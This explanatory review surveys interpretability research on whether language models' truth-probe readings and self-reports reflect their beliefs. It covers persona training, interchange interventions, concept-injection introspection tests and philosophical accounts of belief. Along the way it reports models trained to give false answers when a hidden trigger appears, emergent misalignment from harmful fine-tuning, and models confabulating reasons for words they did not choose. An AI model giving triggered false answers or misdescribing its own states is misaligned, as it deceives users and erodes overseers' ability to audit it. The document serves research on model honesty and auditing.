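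Asad and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained to answer yes/no questions wrongly whenever the message contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a woman's name. With this trigger, versions of Gemma-3-27B and Qwen2.5-72B rated their false answers 0.84 and 0.87 for correctness on average. Asad and colleagues write that these models behave as though they believe the false answer. However, each model rated its answer in the same response, with the trigger still in the message, so the trigger could have changed what the model represented as true or only its answer and rating. Distinguishing these possibilities would require both a truth probe on the activations and a rating without the trigger.

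### Fifteen historical personas

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used probes to test whether a model that plays a historical figure comes to represent that figure's mistakes as true. They chose ten real people, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Alan Turing, and five types of person, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, they generated 120 false statements that the person would have believed and 120 false statements on similar topics that the person would have rejected. One that Darwin would have believed was "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", which refers to a substance that physicists once thought filled space.

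The study compares five ways of changing a model's outlook, two of which leave its weights unchanged. In one, the researchers described a character in an opening instruction. In the other, they gave the model up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, written in the first person without naming the character.

The other three change the model's weights. In persona fine-tuning, the researchers trained the model further on 300 answers written in character. Character training starts from a short document describing the character's voice and worldview. The researchers trained the model to prefer responses that fit this document over its own out-of-character responses, and then trained it on descriptions of itself written as the character. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples, here bad medical advice, to behave badly on unrelated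 subjects too. It does not involve a historical persona, and the main test for these models used false statements that denied historical atrocities or praised the people responsible for them.

Each probe's raw score s depends partly on the format of the text, so the researchers converted it to

(s − F) / (T − F)

where F and T are the model's average scores for known false and true statements. A result of 0 is typical of a false statement and 1 of a true one. The shift is the change in this value after training.

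The researchers also tested behaviour by writing a false claim into the model's previous turn and challenging it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim, to see whether the model would reason from it. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training | Probe shift | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
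|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After persona fine-tuning, the model answered questions about its name, birthplace and period in character 98.4% of the time. Yet false statements its character would have believed still scored only 0.43 on the truth readings, compared with 0.86 for true statements the character would have accepted. The training changed the model's answers much more than it changed these readings.

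Character training and emergent misalignment produced similar behaviour but different internal shifts. Both models defended false claims more than half the time, but the probe shift after character training was less than half as large as after emergent misalignment. The amount of training does not explain this difference. With 7,049 examples each, training Llama to speak as Ada Lovelace moved its probe readings by 0.17, while training it on the harmful examples moved them by 0.44.

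### How reliable are the three shifts?

The order of the three shifts is better supported than the sizes of the gaps between them. The figure for emergent misalignment concerns atrocities, while the other two concern outdated beliefs. The +0.124 for character training also appears in the study as a different quantity, the shift at layer 30 for falsehoods the persona believed minus the shift for falsehoods it rejected. At layer 56, where the researchers measured emergent misalignment, this difference was +0.201 for character training and about −0.03 for persona fine-tuning. The layer-56 values are more reliable because, in layers 24 to 30, a probe trained on plain text could not tell true statements from false ones in chat format.

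Retraining the probe complicates the comparison, as it did with the ally and the rival. Character training changed the model's truth direction, so Sturgeon and colleagues trained a new probe on each altered model. The layer-56 difference was +0.201 with the new probe, +0.04 with the original probe and scale, and +0.39 with the original direction and a scale recalculated for the altered model. All three values are positive, so character training probably did move the readings, but the size of the shift depends heavily on the method of measurement. For emergent misalignment, the original probe gave a larger shift than the retrained one, such as 0.48 instead of 0.29 on denials of historical atrocities.

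Character training also affected true statements that the persona would have rejected. The Llama models denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the base model, and the retrained probes gave lower scores to truths that the persona's era rejected than to truths it accepted. Here the answers and the retrained probes' scores moved in the same direction, although the original probe did not show the drop.

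In other cases, the models' behaviour changed while their truth readings barely changed. The models with emergent misalignment defended false statements of every kind at high rates, including errors about ordinary facts, such as "Paris is the capital city of Germany." Llama's truth readings on such statements had moved by only 0.01. The researchers suggest that the training made the models more rigid in general, so they stood by whatever they appeared to have said.

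Within the persona-tuned Llama models, truth readings were only weakly related to behaviour. The models defended statements with a reading one standard deviation below average about 7% of the time, and those one standard deviation above average about 27% of the time. So at both levels, the models defended some statements but not others with similar readings. Some of this variation could be chance, because the program generated each response only once, at a temperature of 0.7.

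None of these comparisons is a strict counterexample pair, because Sturgeon and colleagues took the reading when the statement appeared in a user's message and tested behaviour in a separate conversation. They also supplied the false claim themselves in the behavioural tests, so the results do not show how often a model playing Darwin would have asserted each statement unprompted. The study still makes it likely that a model can speak in character while its truth readings barely change.

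The persona may affect the answer here as the audience does in the game. Sturgeon and colleagues found a second direction that separated, with 95.2% accuracy, falsehoods the persona would have believed from those it would have rejected. This direction was almost perpendicular to the truth direction, so the model represents what an era believed separately from what is true. Both readings, together with the persona the model is playing, might determine the answer where the truth reading alone does not. The study did not test this, or whether the model uses the second direction when it speaks in character.

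### Why did the readings flip in the conversations?

These results seem to conflict with those from Gemma 3, but the two studies measured different things. Lampinen and colleagues suggested that role-play caused the flips in Gemma 3, so one might expect playing Darwin to reverse a model's truth readings for the aether.

| | Lampinen and colleagues | Sturgeon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Where the probe reads | The word "Yes" or "No" in the model's turn | The last token of a statement in the user's turn |
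| Statements that could change | Answers about the topic of the conversation | False claims that the persona would have believed |
| Probe training | Generic questions, with and without the opposite-day script | Plain true and false statements outside any chat |
| Source of the role | A conversation in which the model seems to have taken the role already | A description, biographical facts or further training |
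| Result | Whether the factual answer scores above the other one | Where a statement falls between typical false and true ones |

The difference may depend on where the reading is taken. When Gemma processes "Yes" in its own turn, the word is part of what its character is saying. A statement in the user's turn belongs to someone else, so the model can process it without making the character assert it. This would fit the scripted argument about consciousness, in which Gemma's readings switched back and forth with the side it was playing. However, Sturgeon and colleagues report that their results changed little when they placed the statements in the model's own turn. Position alone may therefore not explain the difference, although that check did not use questions followed by "Yes" or "No".

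The choice of statements could matter more. In the chakras conversation, the model appeared to make claims about chakras for several turns before the researchers asked about them. The persona study used descriptions and biographical facts to set up a character, but did not have the model argue for the claims being tested. Gemma's readings for general facts also stayed mostly on the correct side after the same conversations. The aether may have been more like these general facts than like the topic of a conversation. If so, a role changes the readings mainly for claims the model seems to have endorsed earlier in the text.

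Differences in probe training are harder to interpret. The opposite-day examples served the same purpose as the rival trials in the game, but the readings still flipped after the chakras conversation. The persona study trained its probes on plain statements, with no role calling for a false answer, so they were less protected against tracking something other than truth, yet their readings changed less. This does not show that they measure truth better, because a probe could also give steady readings by tracking a property that role-play does not change, such as how plausible a sentence sounds outside the conversation.

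The Gemma study compares two answers to the same question, while the persona study averages scores over many statements and never compares a statement with its negation. An average could rise by 0.05 because every score rose slightly, or because a few scores crossed the boundary between true and false while the rest stayed the same.

### An experiment that could decide

To separate these explanations, researchers could apply both methods to one model and one set of claims. They might have Gemma 3 or Llama 3.3 play Darwin and ask it about the aether. The prompt would either only describe Darwin or also include several turns in which the model appears to have defended the aether. The researchers would test each claim both as a statement from the user and as a question that the model answers "Yes" or "No". They would score the activations with both kinds of probe, giving eight combinations for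 each claim.

| If the flip depends on | The readings should reverse |
|---|---|
| The model's own assertion | At the model's "Yes" or "No" but not in the user's statement, with or without the earlier defence |
| Claims earlier in the text | After the model has appeared to defend the aether, in both positions |
| How the probe was trained | With one probe but not the other, on the same activations |

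More than one factor may matter. For example, the readings might reverse only at the model's own answer, and only after the model has defended the claim. This would fit both studies.

The claims should include truths Darwin would have rejected, falsehoods he would have rejected, and falsehoods he would have believed. Otherwise a probe that tracked Darwin's opinions could be mistaken for one that tracked the truth, just as the ally trials could not separate the bit from the prescribed answer. Swapping which claims the model defends would separate Darwin's general opinions from what the text has already said.

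The researchers would also need to record the model's own answer to every question, at temperature zero, with and without the role. They should decide in advance how close two truth readings must be to count as the same. If the model denies that the aether carries light when it speaks as itself but affirms it as Darwin, and the truth readings match, the two answers form a counterexample pair across roles. If the reading changes every time the answer does, the experiment would give no reason to separate the model's answer from the truth it represents, at least for those claims and roles.

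## Does the internal state cause the report, and does the report describe it?

Suppose a truth reading and a model's answer always changed together. The reading could still have no effect on the answer, and even if it had one, the model could still describe its own state wrongly. Three claims therefore need separate evidence:

- *Covariation*: the feature and the report change together.
- *Causation*: the feature helps to produce the report.
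- *Description*: what the report says about the feature is correct.

A feature can covary with the report without causing it, for example if the network copies its finished answer into a number that no later step uses.

A feature can also cause a report that misdescribes it. If a researcher edits a model's activations so that it answers "no" to every question, it will answer "no" when asked whether anyone has edited its activations. The edit causes that answer, but the answer is false. A correct self-description also need not depend on the state it describes. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, notes that a model might correctly call itself a transformer because training taught it to, without inspecting its internal states.

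Most of a model's answers make no claim about the model. If it answers "No" when asked whether sound can travel through a vacuum, the answer is about sound, so the only questions are whether the internal state varies with the answer and whether it causes the answer. Whether the answer also describes the internal state matters when researchers ask a model about that state.

### Copying a state from one run to another

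Besides steering, a common way to test causation is the interchange intervention, which has four steps:

1. Run the model on a source prompt and record its activations.
2. Start a second run on a target prompt and pause it at a chosen layer and position.
3. Replace some or all of the target's activations with the recorded ones.
4. Let the remaining layers finish, and compare the answer with those from the two unedited runs.

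If the researchers copy everything that the later steps use from the source run into the target run, both runs must produce the same probabilities. A different result would mean that they had missed something, such as the stored results for earlier positions. Matching probabilities are a check on the copying procedure, but they don't identify which part of the state matters.

Copying a single direction is more informative. If u is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the edited state is

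h_new = h_target + [u · (h_source − h_target)] u

This replaces the target's value along u with the source's and changes nothing else. In the two-number model from earlier, the first number is the score for "Yes" and the second is the score for "No". For example, the target state could be (2, 1) and the source state (3, 4).

| What is copied | New state | P(Yes) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (2, 1) | 0.73 |
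| The whole state | (3, 4) | 0.27 |
| The difference between the numbers | (1, 2) | 0.27 |
| The sum of the numbers | (4, 3) | 0.73 |
| The first number | (3, 1) | 0.88 |

Copying the difference is enough to transfer the source's answer, and copying the sum has no effect. Copying only the first number moves the probability the wrong way, because the source's larger second number is not copied with it. To test whether a direction is necessary for an answer, researchers can instead remove it, or hold it at its original value while they change something else.

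Researchers can also use edits to create counterexample pairs, which is useful because they seldom find two prompts that match exactly in a feature. The edited state (3, 1) and the source (3, 4) have the same first number but different probabilities, so the first number does not determine the probability over a range that includes edited states.

The edited state may, however, be one that no prompt produces. Suppose the two numbers added up to 3 in every state that came from a real prompt. The first number would then determine the second, and therefore the probability, in all of those states. Copying the first number from (1, 2) into (2, 1) would give (1, 1), with a probability of 0.50 instead of the 0.27 that (1, 2) gives. A researcher who counted this as a counterexample would reject a claim that holds for every real prompt. A researcher could also accept a false claim if an edit sets off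 a computation that never occurs in normal use. And an effect found with one prompt may not recur with another, as with the steering vector that reversed its effect during Gemma's chakras conversation.

### A route from story to answer

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) used these interventions to trace how Llama-3-70B-Instruct answers questions about what story characters believe. Suppose Bob fills one container with beer, then Carla fills another with coffee, and neither can see what the other does. When asked what Carla believes her container holds, the model should answer "coffee". It answered 95.7% of such questions correctly, and 99% when the story stated who could see whom.

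The researchers proposed that the model looks up the answer in two steps. As it processes the story, it marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind, and stores the marks for Carla and her container alongside the mark for the drink. When it reaches the question, it uses the marks for Carla and her container to retrieve the drink's mark, "second drink", and then uses that mark to retrieve the word "coffee".

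To test this, they ran another story in which the correct answer was the first drink, tea, and copied the hidden state at the last position into the original run. If that state contained only the mark, the model should answer "beer", the first drink in its own story. If the state already contained the word, the model should answer "tea". In tests on 80 samples, the answer changed to "beer" almost every time when the copied state came from layers 34 to 52, and to "tea" beyond layer 56. The "beer" result is strong evidence for the proposed route, since "beer" was not the correct answer to either question. Only 20 of the state's 8,192 dimensions were enough for the mark, and 33 were enough for the word.

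The mark affects the answer but does not determine it. "Second drink" leads to "coffee" in this story and to some other word in another, so the same mark can occur with different answers. In the proposed mechanism, the mark and the drinks stored earlier in the text together determine the answer. A feature can therefore be a cause of a report that does not supervene on it.

The study does not address whether the report describes the internal state, because the answer "coffee" is a claim about Carla, not about the network's internal state. Prakash and colleagues also kept only questions that the model had answered correctly. Their edits changed these correct answers to other, predictable ones, so the study does not show whether a similar edit would correct the model when it attributes the wrong belief to a character.

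### Two answers competing in the hidden states

*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) studies how Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B answer factual questions that come with a false claim. One prompt attributes to the Encyclopedia Britannica the claim that Fiat made the Infiniti QX, which Nissan made, and asks who made the car. The model writes out its reasoning and then a final answer.

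The researchers treat the representations of "Nissan" and "Fiat" in the hidden states as competing beliefs. To measure them, they take a hidden state from the reasoning and insert it into a separate run on the sentence "Sure, I'll tell you about x", replacing the state for "x". They do this at different layers, and the model continues the sentence each time. The state scores 1 for Nissan if any continuation mentions Nissan, and 0 otherwise. A candidate's *belief dominance* is its average score over states from many layers and positions. If 60% of the states score for Nissan and 35% for Fiat, the difference is 0.25 in favour of Nissan, the true answer.

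| What came with the question | Median difference, Gemma | Median difference, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| A neutral mention of the false answer | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The false claim, from an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The false claim, from a reliable source | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| The false claim, and an instruction to trust the model's own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| The false claim, and an instruction to trust the user | −0.49 | 0.12 |

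The difference also tended to be positive when the model gave the true answer and negative when it gave the false one. Some of this pattern may reflect the text, because the hidden states come from the model's written reasoning. For example, a state may yield "Fiat" simply because the model has just written "Fiat".

To test causation, the researchers took a hidden state that yielded the answer the model had not chosen. They doubled this state, added it to the computation at every tenth token, and rescaled each result to its original length. They then measured the gap between the two answers' scores. By chance, the gap would move in the intended direction in 50% of cases. It did so in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases on factual questions, depending on the model and the answer they were promoting, and in 67.3% to 82.6% on a second task, which asked whom a pronoun referred to.

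An intervention could count as a success in these rates without changing the answer. For example, if Nissan's lead over Fiat shrank from 4 to 3.9, the intervention counted as a success, although the model would still answer "Nissan". The results support an influence on the answer but do not show how often the answer changed. The edits also began partway through the reasoning, so some of their effect may have come through the words the model wrote afterward.

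### Can the model report its own belief dominance?

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues then tested whether the models' reports describe the internal state. They sorted the dominance scores into low, middle and high. Without explaining what these labels meant, they showed each model 30 labeled questions and asked it to label new ones. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. On factual questions, the two models were right 42% to 54% of the time. On the pronoun task, Gemma was right 39% and 43% of the time for the two candidates, while Llama's 35% and 34% were not significantly better than chance.

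They also added a state for the false answer while Gemma was labelling a factual question. The share of "high" labels for that answer rose from 17% to 47%, although the text was the same. They take this as evidence that the model monitors its own state rather than just picking up patterns in the questions.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that the questions contain enough information to predict the labels. They trained simple classifiers on the vectors that the network looks up for two names, such as "Paris" and "Rome", before any layer has processed them. The classifiers had no access to the rest of the prompt, including the false claim. For Llama, they correctly labelled 49% of the true answers and 57% of the false ones, compared with 46% and 54% for the model itself. For Gemma, the classifiers scored 55% and 48%, and the model 48% and 42%. The names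 may be informative because some are much more common than others, which affects how well a model remembers facts about them.

The comparison is uneven because the classifiers had up to 450 training examples and the models had only 30. It shows that a model could beat chance without consulting its own belief dominance, but it does not establish that the models used the names. Singh and colleagues extend the argument to the intervention. If the model estimates the label from its representation of "Rome", adding a state for "Rome" will change the estimate. The representation then affects the report, even if the model has no access to the fact that it has that representation.

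### Asking about an injected concept

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested a model's self-reports by injecting a vector for a known concept into its activations. To get the vector for a word, Lindsey recorded the activations just before the model replied to "Tell me about" that word, and subtracted the average activations for other words. Lindsey told the model in the prompt that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into its activations, then asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about.

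A response counted as a success only if the model named the right concept and reported detecting a thought before it used the word for that concept. The required order excludes cases where the model infers the injection from its own output. With the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. On 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one.

The prompt was the same with and without the injection, so the difference in the reports must come from the change in the activations. A feature that only covaried with the reports would not produce this difference. But the model failed on about 80% of trials. In one failure, after an injection of "ocean", it denied detecting anything and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed", so the concept had affected its words even though its description of itself was wrong. Injections that were too strong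 produced garbled text.

Priming also mattered. When the model was asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, with no mention of injections, its response suggested the injected concept in 2 of 50 trials. Even in successful trials, Lindsey could verify only that the model had detected an injection and named the concept. The model's claims that a thought felt intrusive or intense may be embellishments.

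A second experiment shows more clearly that an internal state can cause a false report. Lindsey wrote an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's previous turn and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually replied, correctly, that the word was an accident. When Lindsey injected the vector for "bread" before the word, the model more often claimed that it had intended to say "bread", and made up a reason. Injecting a different concept, or injecting "bread" after the word, did not have the same effect. The claim was false, since Lindsey had chosen the word, but it depended on an earlier internal state, which is evidence that the model consults such states.

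### What else could produce these reports?

An injection may make a model more likely to say "yes" to anything. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) tested small open models by injecting concepts while asking questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The injections made "yes" more likely by as much on these questions as on the question about injected thoughts, so the apparent detection was only a general bias toward "yes". This bias does not explain Lindsey's result for Opus 4.1, because that model did not say "yes" more often to unrelated questions in the same kind of control.

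Another possibility is that the model detects something unusual without detecting an injection. In Lindsey's experiment, the unusual state and the injection always occurred together. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept but did not alter its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had reproduced Lindsey's pattern on the original task, but they often classed these trials as injections too. When the researchers offered "manipulation through the text" as a third option, the models still could not reliably distinguish the two kinds of trial.

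Correctly naming the concept does not rule this explanation out. A general sense of something unusual would not supply the word "bread", but the injected vector also makes that word more likely, so a model that has already said "yes" could fill in the name without recognising anything about its state. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) scored detection and naming separately in tests on Llama and Qwen models. According to Singh and colleagues, it argues that models detect an anomaly but cannot identify the concept.

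Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used, and they conclude that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, not that models lack it. They also require more than a correct report with the right cause. For example, a program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the length of a hidden state exceeds some limit. Its reports could be accurate and depend on the alteration, but Singh and colleagues would not call this introspection, because the program has no representation *about* its other representations. Lindsey sets a similar requirement and acknowledges that the experiments provide only indirect evidence that the models meet it.

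An auditor may not need introspection in the strong sense, since she could use the program's reports without it if they were reliable. But the trials with the obsessed prompt are a problem for her too, because they show that a report that is accurate in one experiment can be wrong when something other than an injection makes the state unusual.

Some internal states can affect a model's computation without changing its answer. *Latent Introspection* (2026) injected a concept into a model during one turn of a conversation, removed the injection, and asked the model about it in the next turn. The model's most likely answer was "no" whether or not a concept had been injected, but its intermediate layers contained a signal that distinguished the two cases. The model's denial was therefore poor evidence that no concept had been injected.

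### Swapping concepts the model is ready to put into words

A model might be able to report some parts of its state but not others. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* takes this idea from a theory of the brain in which a small amount of information enters a shared "workspace" where many processes can use it. Anthropic's summary of the research, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), gives the example that people can describe an image that comes to mind but mostly can't describe how they adjust their posture.

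The researchers looked for the reportable part with a method they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ they calculate

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The derivative measures how a small change in the hidden state at position t affects the last layer's state at that position or a later one, t′. The average covers 1,000 prompts. Multiplying a hidden state by J_ℓ, normalising the result and then multiplying by the output weights gives each vocabulary entry a score. The score measures how strongly the hidden state tends to make the model produce that entry, now or later, so each entry has its own direction at each layer.

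In one test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered "Soccer". When they swapped the state's values along the directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's five most probable outputs in 88% of trials.

They also took an ordinary vector for each concept, obtained by much the same method as Lindsey's, and split it into a part that a few lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance. With both parts scaled to the same size, swaps using the first part succeeded in 59% of trials and swaps using the remainder in 5%. The remainder's success rate fell to zero when the researchers held the lens directions at their original values, which suggests that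 the remainder had worked only by changing those values.

The method selects directions for their average effect on output words, so some link between these directions and the model's reports is built in. The results on unspoken reasoning steps are harder to predict from the method alone. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal as a spider, though the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" in the model's internal state changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, the swap made the new concept's answer the most probable one 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swaps of the answer, which is evidence against the possibility that the "spider" direction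 simply contained some of the answer "8".

The swaps often failed when the same concept was used in several kinds of prompt. The researchers replaced "France" with "China", for example, in prompts about a country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 prompt types using countries, months, animals and numbers, the answer for the new concept ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the size of the swap. Failures were most common where the original concept was only weakly present along its lens direction. Number swaps succeeded least often, perhaps because the model handles small numbers elsewhere or because the lens does not capture them well.

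One experiment tested whether a feature that affects a report also affects the rest of the model's behaviour. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its hidden states.

| Task | Result after the swap |
|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | "French" instead of "Spanish" |
| Name a famous author in that language | Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez |
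| Continue the passage | Still in Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | Still correct |

The lens showed "Spanish" at similar rates in all four tasks before the swap, and the pattern held across eight passages. The feature therefore controlled the answer in the naming task, but in the continuation task it correlated with the language of the output without controlling it.

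After the swap, the model's answer, "French", matches the edited feature but is wrong about the passage and about whatever other part of the model's state keeps the continuation in Spanish. Someone who relied on this answer would wrongly predict the language of the continuation, even though the answer has a clear internal cause. Ordinary prompts may never produce such a divided state, so the experiment does not show how often these mismatches occur in normal use. To estimate that, researchers would need to compare the model's answers with its continuations on unedited passages, including some whose language is hard to identify.

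## When does a reported answer express a belief of the system?

After Anthropic's researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in a model's hidden states, the model called a Spanish passage French but went on continuing it in Spanish. Whether it believed the passage was in French depends on what a belief is, which philosophers dispute. Some hold that a belief is an internal representation that the system uses. Others hold that it is a pattern of dispositions, or whatever the best interpretation of the system ascribes to it. The facts that two systems must share in order to share a belief therefore differ from one account to another.

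### Three accounts of belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein look for beliefs inside the network. On their account, a model has an internal representation of truth if it tags sentences as true or false, or with some level of confidence, and uses those tags along with other information to determine its output. The base of a belief is then a feature of the activations together with the later steps that use it. The feature alone is not enough, since the same feature might guide the answers of one model and have no effect in another.

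According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), dispositionalists hold that believing something means having suitable dispositions across many actual and possible circumstances. In Robert Stalnaker's 1984 version, a person who believes that P is disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy their desires if P and their other beliefs were true. For example, someone who wants to stay dry and believes that it will rain is disposed to take an umbrella. "Wide" versions also include dispositions to have conscious experiences. In versions that leave these out, the base of a language model's dispositions is whatever determines its responses across those circumstances, such as its weights, the decoding rule and any tools.

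Interpretationists ask what beliefs an ideal interpreter would ascribe to a system. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, traces this approach to Donald Davidson and David Lewis in the 1970s. Davidson allowed the interpreter only behavioural evidence, while Lewis imagined an interpreter who knows everything about a man named Karl as a physical system and must work out from this what Karl believes, desires and means. Chalmers adds a version for computers, in which the interpreter knows the network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, along with relevant facts about its surroundings.

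The accounts can disagree about two systems that behave identically. For example, one program might compute its answers while another looks up the same answers in an enormous table. If behaviour alone determines belief, the two programs have the same beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein could deny this, because the lookup program has no step that tags a sentence as true and then uses the tag. Lewis's interpreter could also treat the two programs differently.

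### A belief that no current activation carries

People keep most of their beliefs while they sleep. Chalmers gives the example of believing that Paris is the capital of France. He calls such beliefs dispositional and contrasts them with occurrent attitudes, such as a judgment someone is making at the moment. He suggests that a neural network's activations encode occurrent attitudes and its weights encode dispositional ones. A model translating a recipe could therefore still believe that sound cannot travel through a vacuum, although nothing in its activations concerns sound.

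The activations on one occasion cannot fix a standing belief like this. Suppose two models differ only in their input vector for the token "vacuum", and neither reuses that vector to score output words. If the recipe does not contain this token, neither model uses the vector, so both compute exactly the same activations when translating it. But when a user asks whether sound can travel through a vacuum, one model might answer "No" and the other "Yes". The models would then have different standing beliefs despite having identical activations during the translation, so the standing belief does not strongly supervene on those activations.

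If each setting has fixed weights, a system's standing belief weakly supervenes on its activations, but only trivially, because all the occasions in a setting share the same standing belief whether or not their activations match.

A base that works across models has to include the weights and the range of prompts that count. If W stands for the weights and a(W, x) for the model's most probable answer to prompt x, the disposition depends on

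a(W, x) for every x in a range X

The activations on one occasion determine only one entry in this list. Whether the model has the belief can also depend on the choice of X. Gemma 3 answered nearly all the general questions correctly with an empty prompt but few after the opposite-day script, so its accuracy is about 55% if both situations count equally. A dispositionalist could exclude the script because the user had asked for false answers. That reason doesn't apply to the conversation about chakras, in which nobody asked for false answers and after which Gemma got every chakra question wrong.

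Chalmers thinks that when a model's verdict depends on the prompt, the model makes different judgments at different times and has no stable belief. He compares this with what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing", in which a person neither definitely believes something nor definitely fails to believe it.

### The case against reading beliefs off probes

Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the network partly because a model's behaviour gives limited evidence. An experimenter can let a person choose between a dollar if P is true and a dollar if Q is true, and infer which one the person thinks more likely. A language model cannot receive the dollar, and nobody knows whether it would want one. But researchers can inspect and edit a model's activations in far more detail than they can a person's brain.

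In their early experiments, Levinstein and Herrmann found that the probes then available did not measure beliefs reliably. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained probes on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", none of which contained a negation. When Levinstein and Herrmann tested such probes on negated statements about common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even though they had included other negated sentences in the training data. Burns and colleagues' method, contrast-consistent search, also failed on negations. These results are now dated, since Bao and colleagues' probes handled negated statements better in a larger model.

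Levinstein and Herrmann's conceptual objection still applies to better models. Researchers can only train and test a truth probe on sentences they already know to be true or false. In these sentences, truth coincides with other properties, such as being true and easy to verify online, or being what most Westerners believe. A probe that tracked one of those properties could score perfectly on them and still fail on a disputed question, where an auditor would most want to know what the model believes. Including negated sentences removes one source of confusion but not these.

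### Four standards for a belief-like representation

In their later paper, Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree. The better a representation meets them, the more useful it is to treat it as a belief.

*Accuracy* requires mostly correct readings on questions where the model should know the answer. Similarly, someone interpreting a speaker of an unknown language would begin with whether it is raining rather than with monetary policy. A model can still have false beliefs, but if its supposed beliefs were mostly false, they would not help explain why it performs so well.

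*Coherence* requires the readings to fit together. If a probe gives "The cup is to the right of the dog" a probability of 0.9, it should give nearly the same to "The dog is to the left of the cup" and about 0.1 to the negation. Researchers can test this even when nobody knows the truth. For example, the number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd, so the probabilities a probe gives to "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. But coherence is a weak test on its own, because a probe that tracks what most Westerners believe may be about as coherent as one that tracks the truth.

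*Uniformity* requires the same decoding method to work across topics. If a model stores truth along one direction but reverses it for some topics, Herrmann and Levinstein count the reversal as a different decoding scheme. For example, a score of +2 might mean "true" for statements about cities and "false" for statements about numbers.

Of these standards, uniformity most resembles strong supervenience. Suppose one function links the score to the truth value for cities and another does so for numbers. A city statement and a number statement could then have the same score, even though the model represents one as true and the other as false. If each subject counts as a setting, weak supervenience could hold while strong supervenience failed. Strong supervenience requires only that a single function exist, even if no one can find it, while Herrmann and Levinstein want one that researchers can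 use. They expect that better tools might reveal uniformity in models where simple probes find none.

*Use* requires the model to rely on the representation to produce its output. In one of their invented examples, a user about to go out in the rain can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and the model recommends the umbrella. A researcher then shifts the representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model now recommends the newspaper, this is evidence it was using the representation.

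Use is hard to test because a belief affects the output only in combination with other things, such as whether the model is honest. Accurate beliefs help both an honest model and a deceptive one, but the two give different answers. In the ally and rival game, Jayabahu could read the secret bit from Gemma's activations, but steering along the direction used to read it hardly ever changed the answer. The experiment showed that the bit met the standard of accuracy, but not that it met the standard of use.

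Gemma's flipped readings after the chakras conversation fell short of the accuracy standard if Gemma had come to represent the false answers as true. If it still represented the truth but in reverse for that topic, the readings fell short of the uniformity standard. Herrmann and Levinstein do not add a standard for stability over time, although they say it may be reasonable to expect some beliefs to last through a conversation.

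### Chalmers's thought log

Chalmers wants to extend the search from single beliefs to everything a system believes, wants or supposes. Philosophers call these propositional attitudes. Believing that it is hot outside, for example, is an attitude to the proposition that it is hot outside. He proposes a "thought log" that would list a system's attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might include the goal of winning, a judgment with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move itself.

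A complete log may be impossible. Anyone who believes P arguably also believes "P or Q" for every Q, which gives them infinitely many beliefs. Chalmers suggests recording only active judgments or the most important attitudes. Even then, he finds that each current method gives only part of what a log needs:

- Probes usually need a separate classifier for each proposition, and researchers need to know which training examples are true. They also say little about goals.
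- Sparse autoencoders can find concepts nobody looked for, but a list of active concepts is not a list of beliefs. "Kill" and "humans" are both active whether the model represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".
- Researchers can edit a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the change is fragile. The edited model may still not name the Eiffel Tower when it completes "Rome has a tower called".
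- A model's written reasoning already consists of sentences, but it can omit or misstate what led to the answer.

A match between a feature and an answer is not yet evidence of a belief. The same proposition could be a goal, a belief or an assumption made for the sake of argument, and each would lead to different behaviour.

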